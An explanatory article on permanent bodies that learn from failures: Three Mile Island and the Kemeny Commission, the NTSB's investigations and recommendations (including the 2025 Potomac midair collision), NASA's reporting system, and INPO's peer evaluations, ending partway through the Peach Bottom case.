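# Standing learning institutions created after disasters, from the NTSB and INPO to proposals for AI

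## What is a standing learning institution?

A standing learning institution is a permanent body that repeatedly gathers information about failures, finds their causes, and presses others to act on the lessons. The best-known American examples are the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents; the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants; and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents at chemical plants. Some disasters have led to bodies like these, and others only to a report or a new set of rules. Some people now want a body for artificial intelligence modeled on the NTSB or INPO.

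The American nuclear power industry of the late 1970s shows what a standing learning institution is for, because it didn't have one. It had a regulator, extensive rules and a large store of incident reports, but it still failed to pass on a warning that could have prevented the worst accident in its history.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio with a reactor supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. Operators used the water level in that tank to judge how much water the whole system held. With the valve open, the pressure fell, but the level in the tank rose even though the system was losing water. The operators, apparently relying on the level gauge, interfered with the emergency pumps that were forcing fresh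 water in. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and after about 20 minutes the crew shut a backup valve and stopped the leak. Safety specialists call an event like this, which could have caused serious harm but did not, a near miss.

Eighteen months later, at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators feared that the system was filling completely with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted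 more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the reactor core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

About half the core at Three Mile Island melted, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Very little radiation escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer in the region attributable to the accident. But about 144,000 people left their homes over five days, and in one survey opponents of new nuclear plants outnumbered supporters for the first time. The inquiry estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired, and more if it could not.

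Between the Davis-Besse incident and the Three Mile Island accident, at least four people saw the danger and reported it. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memorandum 13 months before Three Mile Island, warning that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that at full power the Davis-Besse mistake would have uncovered the core. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, independently worked out the problem of a rising level and falling pressure. His report reached Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978, and the company took nine months to answer. An NRC inspector spent some five months trying to interest his own office in what the Davis-Besse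 operators had done, then gave up and went directly to two of the agency's commissioners, whom he met one week before the accident.

None of these warnings reached the utilities. The inquiry, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, also found that relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants on nine earlier occasions, and that the company had not told its customers about any of them. At Three Mile Island itself, the valve had stuck open a year before the accident, and the utility had responded by installing the indicator light that later misled its operators.

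### Five steps, and where the warning stopped

A standing learning institution is an organization whose permanent job is to carry out the five steps needed to learn from each failure. It detects the event, investigates why it happened, recommends a change, follows up until the recipient has either made the change or explained why not, and shares the lesson with everyone who runs the same risk.

Recommendations take various forms. Investigation boards, which are public bodies that investigate accidents but do not regulate, issue safety recommendations. These are formal proposals to a named recipient, who need not accept them. Following up has to be a separate task, because otherwise a recipient could refuse simply by never replying.

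The Davis-Besse warning got surprisingly far through these steps. Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC detected the event and looked into it. The investigation had mixed results. Individual engineers found the right cause, but the NRC's published account did not identify it. That account filed Davis-Besse under "valve malfunction" and left out the fact that the operators had interrupted the emergency pumps, so a reader at another plant would have learned about valves but not about the more important mistake. Inside Babcock & Wilcox, the engineer even recommended a change by requesting new instructions.

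Nobody had the job of following up on the memorandum month after month, and it "fell between the cracks". The Kemeny Commission called the general problem a lack of "closure": people in the industry and the NRC often raised important safety issues and studied them to some depth, but did not resolve them, and the lessons did not reach those who most needed them. The lesson from Davis-Besse was not shared largely because nobody had first settled what the new instruction should be.

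A letter to the utilities might well have changed nothing at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission thought that the engineer's warning, if heeded, could have prevented the accident, and this is plausible, since an instruction to leave the pumps running would have addressed the exact error that destroyed the core. But at the plant, analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports that came in from elsewhere, and they had no guidance on how to do it. Summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the man in the training department who was supposed to review them often did not get to them for several months more. Operators received only one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. They also could not practise for this situation, because the supplier's training simulator could not reproduce a rising water level together with falling pressure. The last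 of the five steps therefore works only if somebody at the receiving end absorbs the lesson.

One reason so many competent people let the matter drop was that regulators and engineers had for years concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, assuming that a plant able to survive this could survive anything smaller. A stuck valve at 9 percent power looked minor by comparison. But combinations of small failures happen much more often than large breaks. Using a 1974 risk study, the Kemeny Commission calculated that the United States, with more than 400 reactor-years of operation, should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island by then. The practical argument for taking near misses seriously is that they provide more cases to learn from. Valves had already stuck open nine times, whereas an industry that waits for a destroyed reactor may have only one case to study.

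### Four kinds of body

Four kinds of body do some or all of this work. They differ in who runs them, what they can compel others to do, and whether they persist.

| Form | Who runs it | What it may compel | Does it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off inquiry | Appointees of a government, for a single event | Often testimony and documents, but no changes | No, it reports and dissolves |
| Regulator | Government | Changes in conduct, through binding rules and penalties | Yes |
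| Investigation board | Government, usually apart from the regulator | Usually evidence, but no changes | Yes |
| Operators' institute | The firms of an industry, which pay for it | Only what its members have agreed to | Yes |

The NTSB is an investigation board and INPO is an operators' institute. The Kemeny Commission was a strong but one-off inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident. President Jimmy Carter created it by executive order two weeks after the accident. Its 12 members included a state governor, a union president, a sociologist, a professor of nuclear engineering and a resident of Middletown, near the plant. In May 1979 Congress gave it the power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Its staff grew to more than 60 people, who took over 150 formal depositions and collected enough material to fill about 300 feet of shelves.

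The great advantage of an inquiry like this is that its members owe nothing to the organizations they are examining. The Kemeny Commission could look at the utility, the supplier and the regulator together, and it was as hard on the regulator, the NRC, as on anyone. It found that the NRC could not provide an acceptable level of safety with its existing organization, staff and attitudes. It recommended replacing the agency's five-member leadership with a single administrator, which a body inside the NRC would have been very unlikely to propose.

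The deadline limited what the inquiry could cover. Carter's order allowed six months from the first meeting to the final report, and the members examined one accident at one plant. One of them, Governor Bruce Babbitt of Arizona, thought the most serious question they had left open was which utilities should be allowed to run nuclear plants at all. He believed there were many indications that other operators were no better than the one at Three Mile Island, but the inquiry had no time to investigate them.

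The order also required the inquiry to dissolve two months after it reported. It delivered its report on October 30, 1979, so by the new year no commission remained to check who had acted on it. The members knew this was a weakness. They had found a history of in-depth studies criticizing the NRC, from inside and outside the agency, and very little sign that any had led to significant improvement.

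Several of their recommendations were therefore for work that would continue after they ended. The Kemeny Commission proposed an oversight committee of up to 15 people to watch both the regulator and the industry and report to the president and Congress at least once a year. It wanted the regulator to assess operating experience systematically and look for patterns in abnormal events. It also told the industry to set and police its own standards, and to gather and analyze experience from every nuclear plant. The utilities had just founded INPO, and the commission named it as an organization that could do the work on standards.

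### When a regulator collects experience

A regulator that also collects operating experience is harder to classify. The NRC was permanent, and well before 1979 it was receiving Licensee Event Reports, in which utilities had to describe and evaluate important incidents. But it did too little with the reports to meet the definition. The Kemeny Commission found that the agency had no systematic method for evaluating the information or searching it for danger signals. The NRC's inspection office had no formal procedure for reviewing the reports and relied on individual employees to remember earlier events. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticized the NRC over this in 1978, and the agency had not corrected it by the time of the 1979 accident.

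After the accident, the NRC set up a new office to review operating data systematically. Walker and Wellock, the agency's own historians, call this a "belated recognition" that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and that no one had absorbed or shared the information. Such an office can qualify as a standing learning institution if it follows up on each lesson until the plants have dealt with it. Being inside a regulator may even help, because a regulator can turn a recommendation into a rule and fine those who ignore it.

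The same powers make people careful about what they report. The Kemeny Commission judged that utilities and suppliers had a strong financial disincentive to evaluate and report safety problems, because a report might bring stricter regulation and nobody could be sure who would pay for it. It recommended substantial penalties for failing to report. Penalties may well produce more reports of events that an inspector would have discovered anyway. They seem less likely to get an operator to admit a harmless mistake that nobody else noticed, and near misses are often of this kind.

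A regulator may also have helped cause the accident. The training program at Three Mile Island met the NRC's standard, and the plant's candidates scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing examinations, yet their training left them unprepared for the accident. The NRC's inspection office concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. The Kemeny Commission pointed out that the operators did not realize for more than two hours that they were losing coolant, so they saw no reason to use those procedures. It also found the procedures inconsistent and misleading. The NRC had missed basic faults in the plant's emergency procedures when it evaluated operator training. A regulator can be a standing learning institution, but it is badly placed to investigate accidents that its own decisions contributed to, which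 is the main argument for giving the investigation to somebody else.

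## How does the NTSB learn from accidents?

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, selected highway crashes, the more serious accidents on railroads, waterways and pipelines, and, since 2022, commercial space flight. It is a small agency for that range of work. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts its staff at 416 in September 2025, down from 445 in fiscal 2024, and its fiscal 2026 budget at $145 million. About three-quarters of that budget pays employees. The request for 2027 is $187 million, but the extra $42 million is a one-time sum for moving the headquarters.

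### From the Commerce Department to an independent board

The duty to investigate aircraft accidents is 40 years older than the NTSB. In the Air Commerce Act of 1926, Congress told the Department of Commerce to find their causes. The same department licensed pilots and ran the airways, so it was often examining its own work. This became a scandal after an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico in 1935. In 1938 Congress set up a separate three-member Air Safety Board, but President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it two years later in a reorganization. Its work went to the Bureau of Aviation Safety at the new Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated airline fares and routes.

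President Lyndon Johnson signed the law creating the Department of Transportation in 1966, and the department took in the federal transport agencies the following year. Congress placed the NTSB inside it as an independent agency. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, lawmakers thought a single organization with a clear mission could do more for safety than the agencies for each kind of transport working separately.

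The board was at first independent within the Department of Transportation, but Congress soon made it a separate agency through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which became law in January 1975. Lawmakers reasoned that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The department regulates much of the transport system, and an accident may expose faults in its regulation. The Kemeny Commission found the same problem at the NRC in 1979.

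Disasters explain only part of this history, and they did more to shape the regulator than the investigators. A collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The investigators gained their independence mostly through administrative reform. The Cutting crash is the clearest case of a disaster helping to bring that independence about, but the body it led to did not last. Aviation accidents were also frequent enough to give a permanent staff work between the famous ones.

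Several rules protect the board's independence today. Under *Chapter 11* of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and at least three must have technical or professional standing in fields such as safety engineering or accident reconstruction. Members may be removed for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. When the board sends budget requests or draft testimony to the White House, it must send them to Congress at the same time, and no other agency may require prior approval.

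### An investigation, step by step

After a major accident, the board sends a team, usually within hours. An investigator-in-charge leads the team, and specialists run separate groups on subjects such as engines, weather, air traffic control and human performance. A board member often goes with them to speak to the press. In 2025, the board sent investigators to 242 accidents in the United States.

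The team has considerable legal powers. An NTSB investigation normally takes priority over those of other federal agencies, although the FBI takes the lead if the attorney general determines that the cause may have been an intentional crime. Section 1134 lets investigators enter the site, inspect records and test wreckage. The board alone decides how to run a test and who may watch it. It can require manufacturers to supply the design data it needs for its own simulations. Section 1113 lets it issue subpoenas, and a federal court can order people to comply and punish anyone who defies the order.

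The NTSB collects facts first and analyzes them later. Companies, unions and agencies with relevant expertise help collect them under the board's control, an arrangement known as the party system. The board then publishes the evidence in a public docket, which for a large accident can run to thousands of pages of test results, interviews and records. It is not allowed to release cockpit voice recordings, only the relevant parts of the transcript.

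For some of the largest accidents, the board also holds a public hearing where witnesses testify under oath. Staff then write a draft report, and the board's members vote on it at a public meeting. The members decide the probable cause, which is the board's formal finding on why the accident happened and may combine several failures. They also approve the safety recommendations, and by law the report must explain the evidence behind each one. In 2025, the members voted on only 18 of the 1,436 reports that the NTSB adopted and left the rest to staff.

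The board then follows up on its recommendations, a step that nobody took after Davis-Besse. Under section 1135, the secretary of transportation must answer each recommendation to the department in writing within 90 days. The secretary must accept it, accept part of it or refuse it, and must give a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing. The board publishes both the recommendation and the answer. Section 1135 does not require companies, states or other recipients to answer, but the board tracks their replies too. It keeps a recommendation open until the recipient has acted, or until the board gives up and closes the file as "unacceptable". Each year it must send Congress a list of the recommendations to the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable.

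Recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. That is a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, but it somewhat overstates compliance because it leaves out open recommendations, even one that the FAA has left undone for ten years. The rate also varies by field. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable overall, but its aviation office closed 17 as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable. The rate also doesn't measure how many accidents the recommendations prevented.

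### Parties with something to lose

The NTSB uses outside specialists in its investigations because an agency of about 400 people cannot keep experts on every aircraft, locomotive and ship. Boeing's engineers, for example, know its airliners better than anyone outside the company. The FAA has a right to take part in aircraft investigations that involve its duties. The NTSB can invite other organizations if their products, employees or operations were involved and they can supply people with technical knowledge. It does not let lawyers or insurers represent a participating organization.

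The companies that know most about an accident are usually the ones that the victims' families will sue. The companies' engineers see the evidence early and help write the factual record, and at the end the companies can submit their own proposed findings. The families cannot take part in the investigation, although the board must brief them before it briefs the public. A manufacturer can influence the result without lying, by being more helpful about the pilot's mistakes than about its own.

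Defenders of the system reply that the parties watch one another. A pilots' union has every reason to point out a design fault, and a manufacturer to point out poor training. Other agencies may join an investigation, but the U.S. Code bars them from the decision on probable cause, and the board excludes private parties from it as well. The board can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about an accident on an Alaska Airlines flight because the company had discussed the case with reporters without permission.

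A January 2024 accident provides decent evidence that the parties to an NTSB investigation do not control its findings. A panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Four bolts that should have held the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the airplane. Boeing and the FAA were both parties to the investigation. The board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failures in training, guidance and oversight, and it named the FAA's ineffective enforcement as a contributing factor.

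The defense works better for conclusions than for facts. Rival parties will catch a slanted claim, but they may miss a question nobody asked, and they have little reason to raise a fault they all share. The board's power to demand design data and run its own simulations is probably the best protection against these omissions, provided it has enough engineers to use it.

### Why its findings bind nobody

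Congress gave the NTSB no power to regulate transport or start enforcement cases, so the board never has to investigate a failure of its own rules. Regulators have to weigh costs, but the board can recommend what it thinks is safest and leave the regulator to explain in public why it will not act. The drawback is that the regulator may not act on a recommendation for years.

Section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code also bars anyone from using any part of a board accident report in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. If the board's finding of probable cause could decide who pays, every party would have a reason to fight over its wording, and witnesses would be more likely to answer through their lawyers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2011) appears among rules that also limit testimony by the board's staff, partly to preserve the board's impartiality.

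People who sue can still use the evidence, because the rules distinguish the board's report, which contains its conclusions, from the investigators' factual reports, which a court may admit. Litigants still argue over how to apply this distinction. *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, arose from the 1989 crash of a United Airlines jet. The plaintiffs planned to put the NTSB's report before the jury, and United and General Electric, the engine's manufacturer, asked the judge to exclude all of it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a later helicopter case in which a court in Washington State struck out both the board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

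Other countries separate investigation from blame in much the same way because they follow a common standard, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The annex, maintained by a United Nations agency called the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), says the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft may send representatives. Because so many aircraft and parts are American, the NTSB leads or supports US participation in more than 450 new foreign cases a year.

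Annex 13 also calls for a final report within 12 months where possible (Wood 2026, *NTSB Final Report*), but American law requires the board to explain a delay to Congress only after two years.

### The collision near Washington, January 29, 2025

At about 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita, Kansas, was about to land on runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight was following Route 4, a helicopter corridor along the Potomac River. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport and fell into the river. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers on the helicopter died.

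The board addressed the route before issuing its final report. Within six weeks of the crash, its investigators had found that a helicopter at the highest altitude allowed on Route 4 might pass only about 75 feet from a jet landing on runway 33. In its urgent report on the route, *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic*, the board counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. These near misses were on record before the crash, but the FAA had not moved the route in response.

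On March 11 the NTSB (2025) called the arrangement "an intolerable risk to aviation safety" and issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to ban helicopters from that stretch of the river whenever runway 33 was in use in either direction, and to find an alternative route. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accepted both recommendations the same day, with exemptions for lifesaving and VIP flights, according to Axios' *NTSB "urgently" recommends permanent helicopter traffic restrictions near DCA* (2025). Three days later the FAA (2025) announced that it was permanently closing the section of Route 4 nearest the airport.

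The wider investigation took the rest of the year. It included a 33-hour public hearing over three days and a docket of more than 19,000 pages. On January 27, 2026, two days before the anniversary of the collision, the board members approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The written report followed in February, close to ICAO's 12-month target.

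The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* summarizes the probable cause as a combination of failures. The helicopter route ran too close to the runway, overworked controllers lost track of the situation, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of errors in their instruments. The board also listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on avoiding collisions as a contributing factor. The board therefore criticized two federal bodies, the FAA and the Army, and an office inside the FAA would probably not have written the same report.

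### The fight over ROTOR and ALERT

The NTSB's most contested recommendation concerns ADS-B In, a technology that shows pilots the traffic around them. It receives signals from aircraft equipped with ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, altitude and speed about once a second. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020 but has never required ADS-B In, which the NTSB has recommended since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

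On the night of the collision, neither aircraft was using ADS-B as the board would have wanted. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, partly because its equipment had failed, though the Army had also authorized the crew to fly without broadcasting. The jet had no ADS-B In display. Such a system can also pick up radar positions that ground stations relay. The NTSB (2026) simulated the flight with ADS-B In and found that the jet's crew would have received a first alert 59 seconds before the collision and a second at 35 seconds. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, told senators that the accident would not have happened with ADS-B In. The simulation cannot prove how the pilots would have reacted, but the first alert would have told them where the helicopter was and given them nearly a minute to look for it.

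Two bills in Congress would turn the board's advice into law. The Senate's bill, the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act, would require ADS-B In on every aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. It would also narrow a military exemption from broadcasting that dates from a 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025. Some House members objected to the cost, especially for owners of small private aircraft. Homendy answered that a portable receiver can cost as little as $400 and fitting the system to an airliner about $50,000.

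In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the ROTOR Act, one vote short of the two-thirds required under a fast-track procedure. House committee leaders had their own bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act. Two days after the vote, the board released a letter refusing to support the ALERT Act because it did not require ADS-B In and fell short on many other recommendations. The bill's sponsors then met the board and rewrote it. In its March *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the board accepted that the new text would address its recommendations once agencies had carried it out. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the House passed the ALERT Act in April. The two chambers then had to reconcile their versions.

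They spent the summer and autumn doing so. The House bill let the FAA decide more of the details and kept wider exemptions for the military. In October the Army's own investigation became public. It recommended both ADS-B In and ADS-B Out for Army aircraft in busy airspace but did not go as far as the Senate's bill, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On November 17 the leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft. The military terms were still unresolved, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026).

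Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee, expected a law before the end of the year. Two days later, Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs its aviation subcommittee, said he would not be surprised if the bill slipped into 2027, which would force lawmakers to start again in a new Congress. On November 23, in *For the Families of 5342 and All of Us Making Aviation Fly* (2026), the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA was still urging them to act.

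By then 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open, according to *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says* (Daleo, 2026). An open recommendation has not necessarily been refused, and some of the changes would take years even with everyone's support. In March 2025, by contrast, the FAA could close a helicopter route by itself, at little cost, while the crash was still in the news. Requiring ADS-B In would cost thousands of aircraft owners money, and extending the requirement to the armed forces would mean overriding the Pentagon. The board's influence seems to be greatest when a single agency can make the change cheaply. For more expensive changes it needs allies, and in this case they include the victims' families, the pilots' union and several senators.

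### Learning from mistakes that hurt nobody

The NTSB mostly learns from accidents. American aviation has a different system for near misses, which grew out of a failure much like the one at Davis-Besse. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The airplane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

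The FAA responded with a program for reporting such incidents, but pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report their own mistakes and hazards they have seen. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, pass urgent hazards to the FAA and the industry, and add the reports to a public database. The system has received more than two million reports.

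The FAA will generally not fine people or suspend their licenses for an unintentional violation if they file a report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. This protection weakens the kind of disincentive to report that the Kemeny Commission found in nuclear power.

Reporting to NASA's system is voluntary, so the number of reports cannot show how often a mistake happens. Once NASA has removed the names, nobody can investigate a case as the NTSB would. NASA also can only pass on warnings. Near Washington, close calls were already on record, but it was up to the FAA to act on them.

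## How does INPO get nuclear operators to learn from one another?

INPO, an institute of nuclear operators, looks for weaknesses at nuclear plants before they cause an accident. It borrows many of its inspectors from the companies it inspects. It has about 300 employees and roughly 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier's (2026) interview with an INPO executive, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. Membership is voluntary, but INPO, which has 22 members, says they include every organization licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

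### Who acted first in 1979

Accounts differ on whether the utilities founded INPO on their own initiative or because the Kemeny Commission told them to. Marvin Fertel told the Senate on behalf of the industry's lobby group that the reforms followed both the accident at Three Mile Island and the commission's recommendations (*Statement for the Record*, 2009). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model, and its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) dates INPO's creation to December 1979, two months after the Kemeny report. But *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, 2026) says the utilities acted without federal direction.

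Four industry associations announced the plan for INPO on June 28, 1979, four months before the Kemeny report, according to *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives* by Roger Mattson (1979), an NRC official. In August the planners described to NRC staff an institute of about 200 people that would evaluate plants, set standards for training and use operating experience to improve it. They hoped to open by January 1980 but still had to convince some 250 utility chief executives. The President's Commission called INPO "recently created" in October, so the December date probably marks its formal start.

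But the industry was acting under pressure, because the commission was already at work and the utilities had good reason to expect harsh criticism. That autumn John Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, said in a talk titled *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events* that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life". A committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, had proposed INPO because it doubted that utilities were choosing, training and evaluating their operators well enough.

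The utilities were also planning a mutual insurance scheme to cover the extraordinary costs of a future accident. By August they expected to make participation in INPO a condition of joining the scheme, so the founders weren't relying on goodwill to recruit members.

### The visit, the grade and the insurance bill

INPO's main tool is the peer evaluation, an inspection of one operator by a team that includes staff from other operators. In 2010, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a typical team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. INPO sent a team to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

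The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and then two weeks on site. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. It also examined maintenance, engineering, training and the plant's methods for finding and correcting mistakes. Writing up the results and reviewing them with INPO's president took another week or two. INPO avoided writing the reports as checklists because it didn't want plants to settle for complying with rules. Each plant had to respond with a plan for fixing the problems. INPO followed the weaker plants more closely and arranged help from other utilities.

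The visitors learn from these inspections too. An engineer who spends two weeks inside another company's plant can take its best practices home. By 2010 about 13,000 experts had taken part in the visits, according to testimony by Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. This may be INPO's most reliable way of spreading lessons, because it doesn't rely on people reading reports, as the industry did before Three Mile Island.

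After an evaluation, INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president met the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and one former industry executive compared the recognition to winning an Academy Award.

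At the meeting, chief executives, who control the budgets, hear bad news in front of colleagues whose respect they want. After explaining a rating of 4 to the whole industry, a chief executive can't easily leave the problem to a subordinate.

A poor grade also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, covers utilities for damage and interruptions at their own plants. It bases its premiums partly on INPO's grades and charges the best plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would obtain equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would probably discuss withdrawing coverage. No utility had tried leaving by the time of the oil spill inquiry.

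INPO also runs the system that accredits utilities' training programs. A national board draws its 16 to 24 members from the nuclear industry, universities, training outside the nuclear industry and people nominated by the NRC. Five of them, including three from outside the utilities, decide every six years whether to renew a program's accreditation. The NRC reviews the process each year to confirm that it meets the intent of the federal training rule. Place calls accreditation the only part of INPO's work directly tied to NRC regulation. In 1979 the whole industry had four training simulators. By 2009 every plant had its own, according to Fertel.

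When something goes wrong at a plant, INPO looks for the cause and for similar events elsewhere. It then sends the other plants a report with recommendations. It shares useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name. Nobody completed this work after Davis-Besse. INPO also visits the plants, so it can check whether operators have learned the lesson.

INPO now relies less on what a team sees during a visit. Since about 2023 all its plants have reported the same data on equipment, power output and events, so managers can compare their plant with any other. INPO also uses the data to sort plants into four categories by how much attention they need. In January 2026 just under 70 percent were in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. This is a sensible goal for the plants, but it is slightly awkward for inspectors because they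 could also meet it by lowering their standards.

### Shared fate

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, gives the best-known explanation of why companies accept all this from a body with no legal power over them. Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident showed the utilities that an unsafe one anywhere in the country threatened them all. In this condition, known as shared fate, one firm's accident would seriously damage every firm in the industry, and even a well-run company could lose its business.

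An accident at one nuclear plant can hurt other operators, largely through public opinion. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, spurred Germany to close all its nuclear plants (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The American liability system also links operators directly through their finances. Under the arrangements Fertel described in 2009, private insurance covered the first $300 million of claims from an accident, and the owners of all 104 American reactors would share the excess, paying up to $100.6 million per reactor.

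Rees calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation". The utilities came to act as a community, with shared standards of conduct and peer pressure to meet them. Rees argues that such self-regulation can be remarkably effective, contrary to what most people would expect.

Shared fate explains why the utilities as a group want a strict INPO, but it doesn't fully explain why each one obeys, since a company could save money on its own plant and rely on the others to protect the industry's reputation. The grades, the annual meeting and the insurance premiums discourage this by making each company bear some of the consequences of its own poor performance.

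INPO's authority also took years to build. Mike Wallace, a former utility executive, said in a 2011 presentation, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. A review by senior executives then gave it more authority. During its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

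A nuclear accident in one country can also affect operators in others. After the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, nuclear operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to exchange lessons and good practices. WANO works through regional centers, including one in Atlanta that operates alongside INPO and covers North America, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and some plants in China. Several utilities moved from the Moscow center to the Paris one because of Russia's war in Ukraine, and another center is under development in Shanghai. INPO lends WANO staff and is helping it adopt continuous monitoring, partly because poor performance abroad could harm American plants.

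### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of INPO's authority came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant run by Philadelphia Electric. The fullest account is a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a member of the company's board on January 11, 1988. Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin (1988), later forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO had spotted the decline of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant by December 1984. Its inspectors told the company's top executives that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct their staff. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to the company's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", but management became defensive. In April 1986 Pate met the chief executive again, after operators had mishandled the control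 rods that regulate the reactor's power. Similar mistakes had already happened at other plants, but Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on them.

The NRC was worried too. It criticized sloppy work and complacency in a June 1986 report, and in November its chairman met privately with the company's chief executive. By then INPO had re-evaluated the plant, found some improvement and raised its grade to 4.

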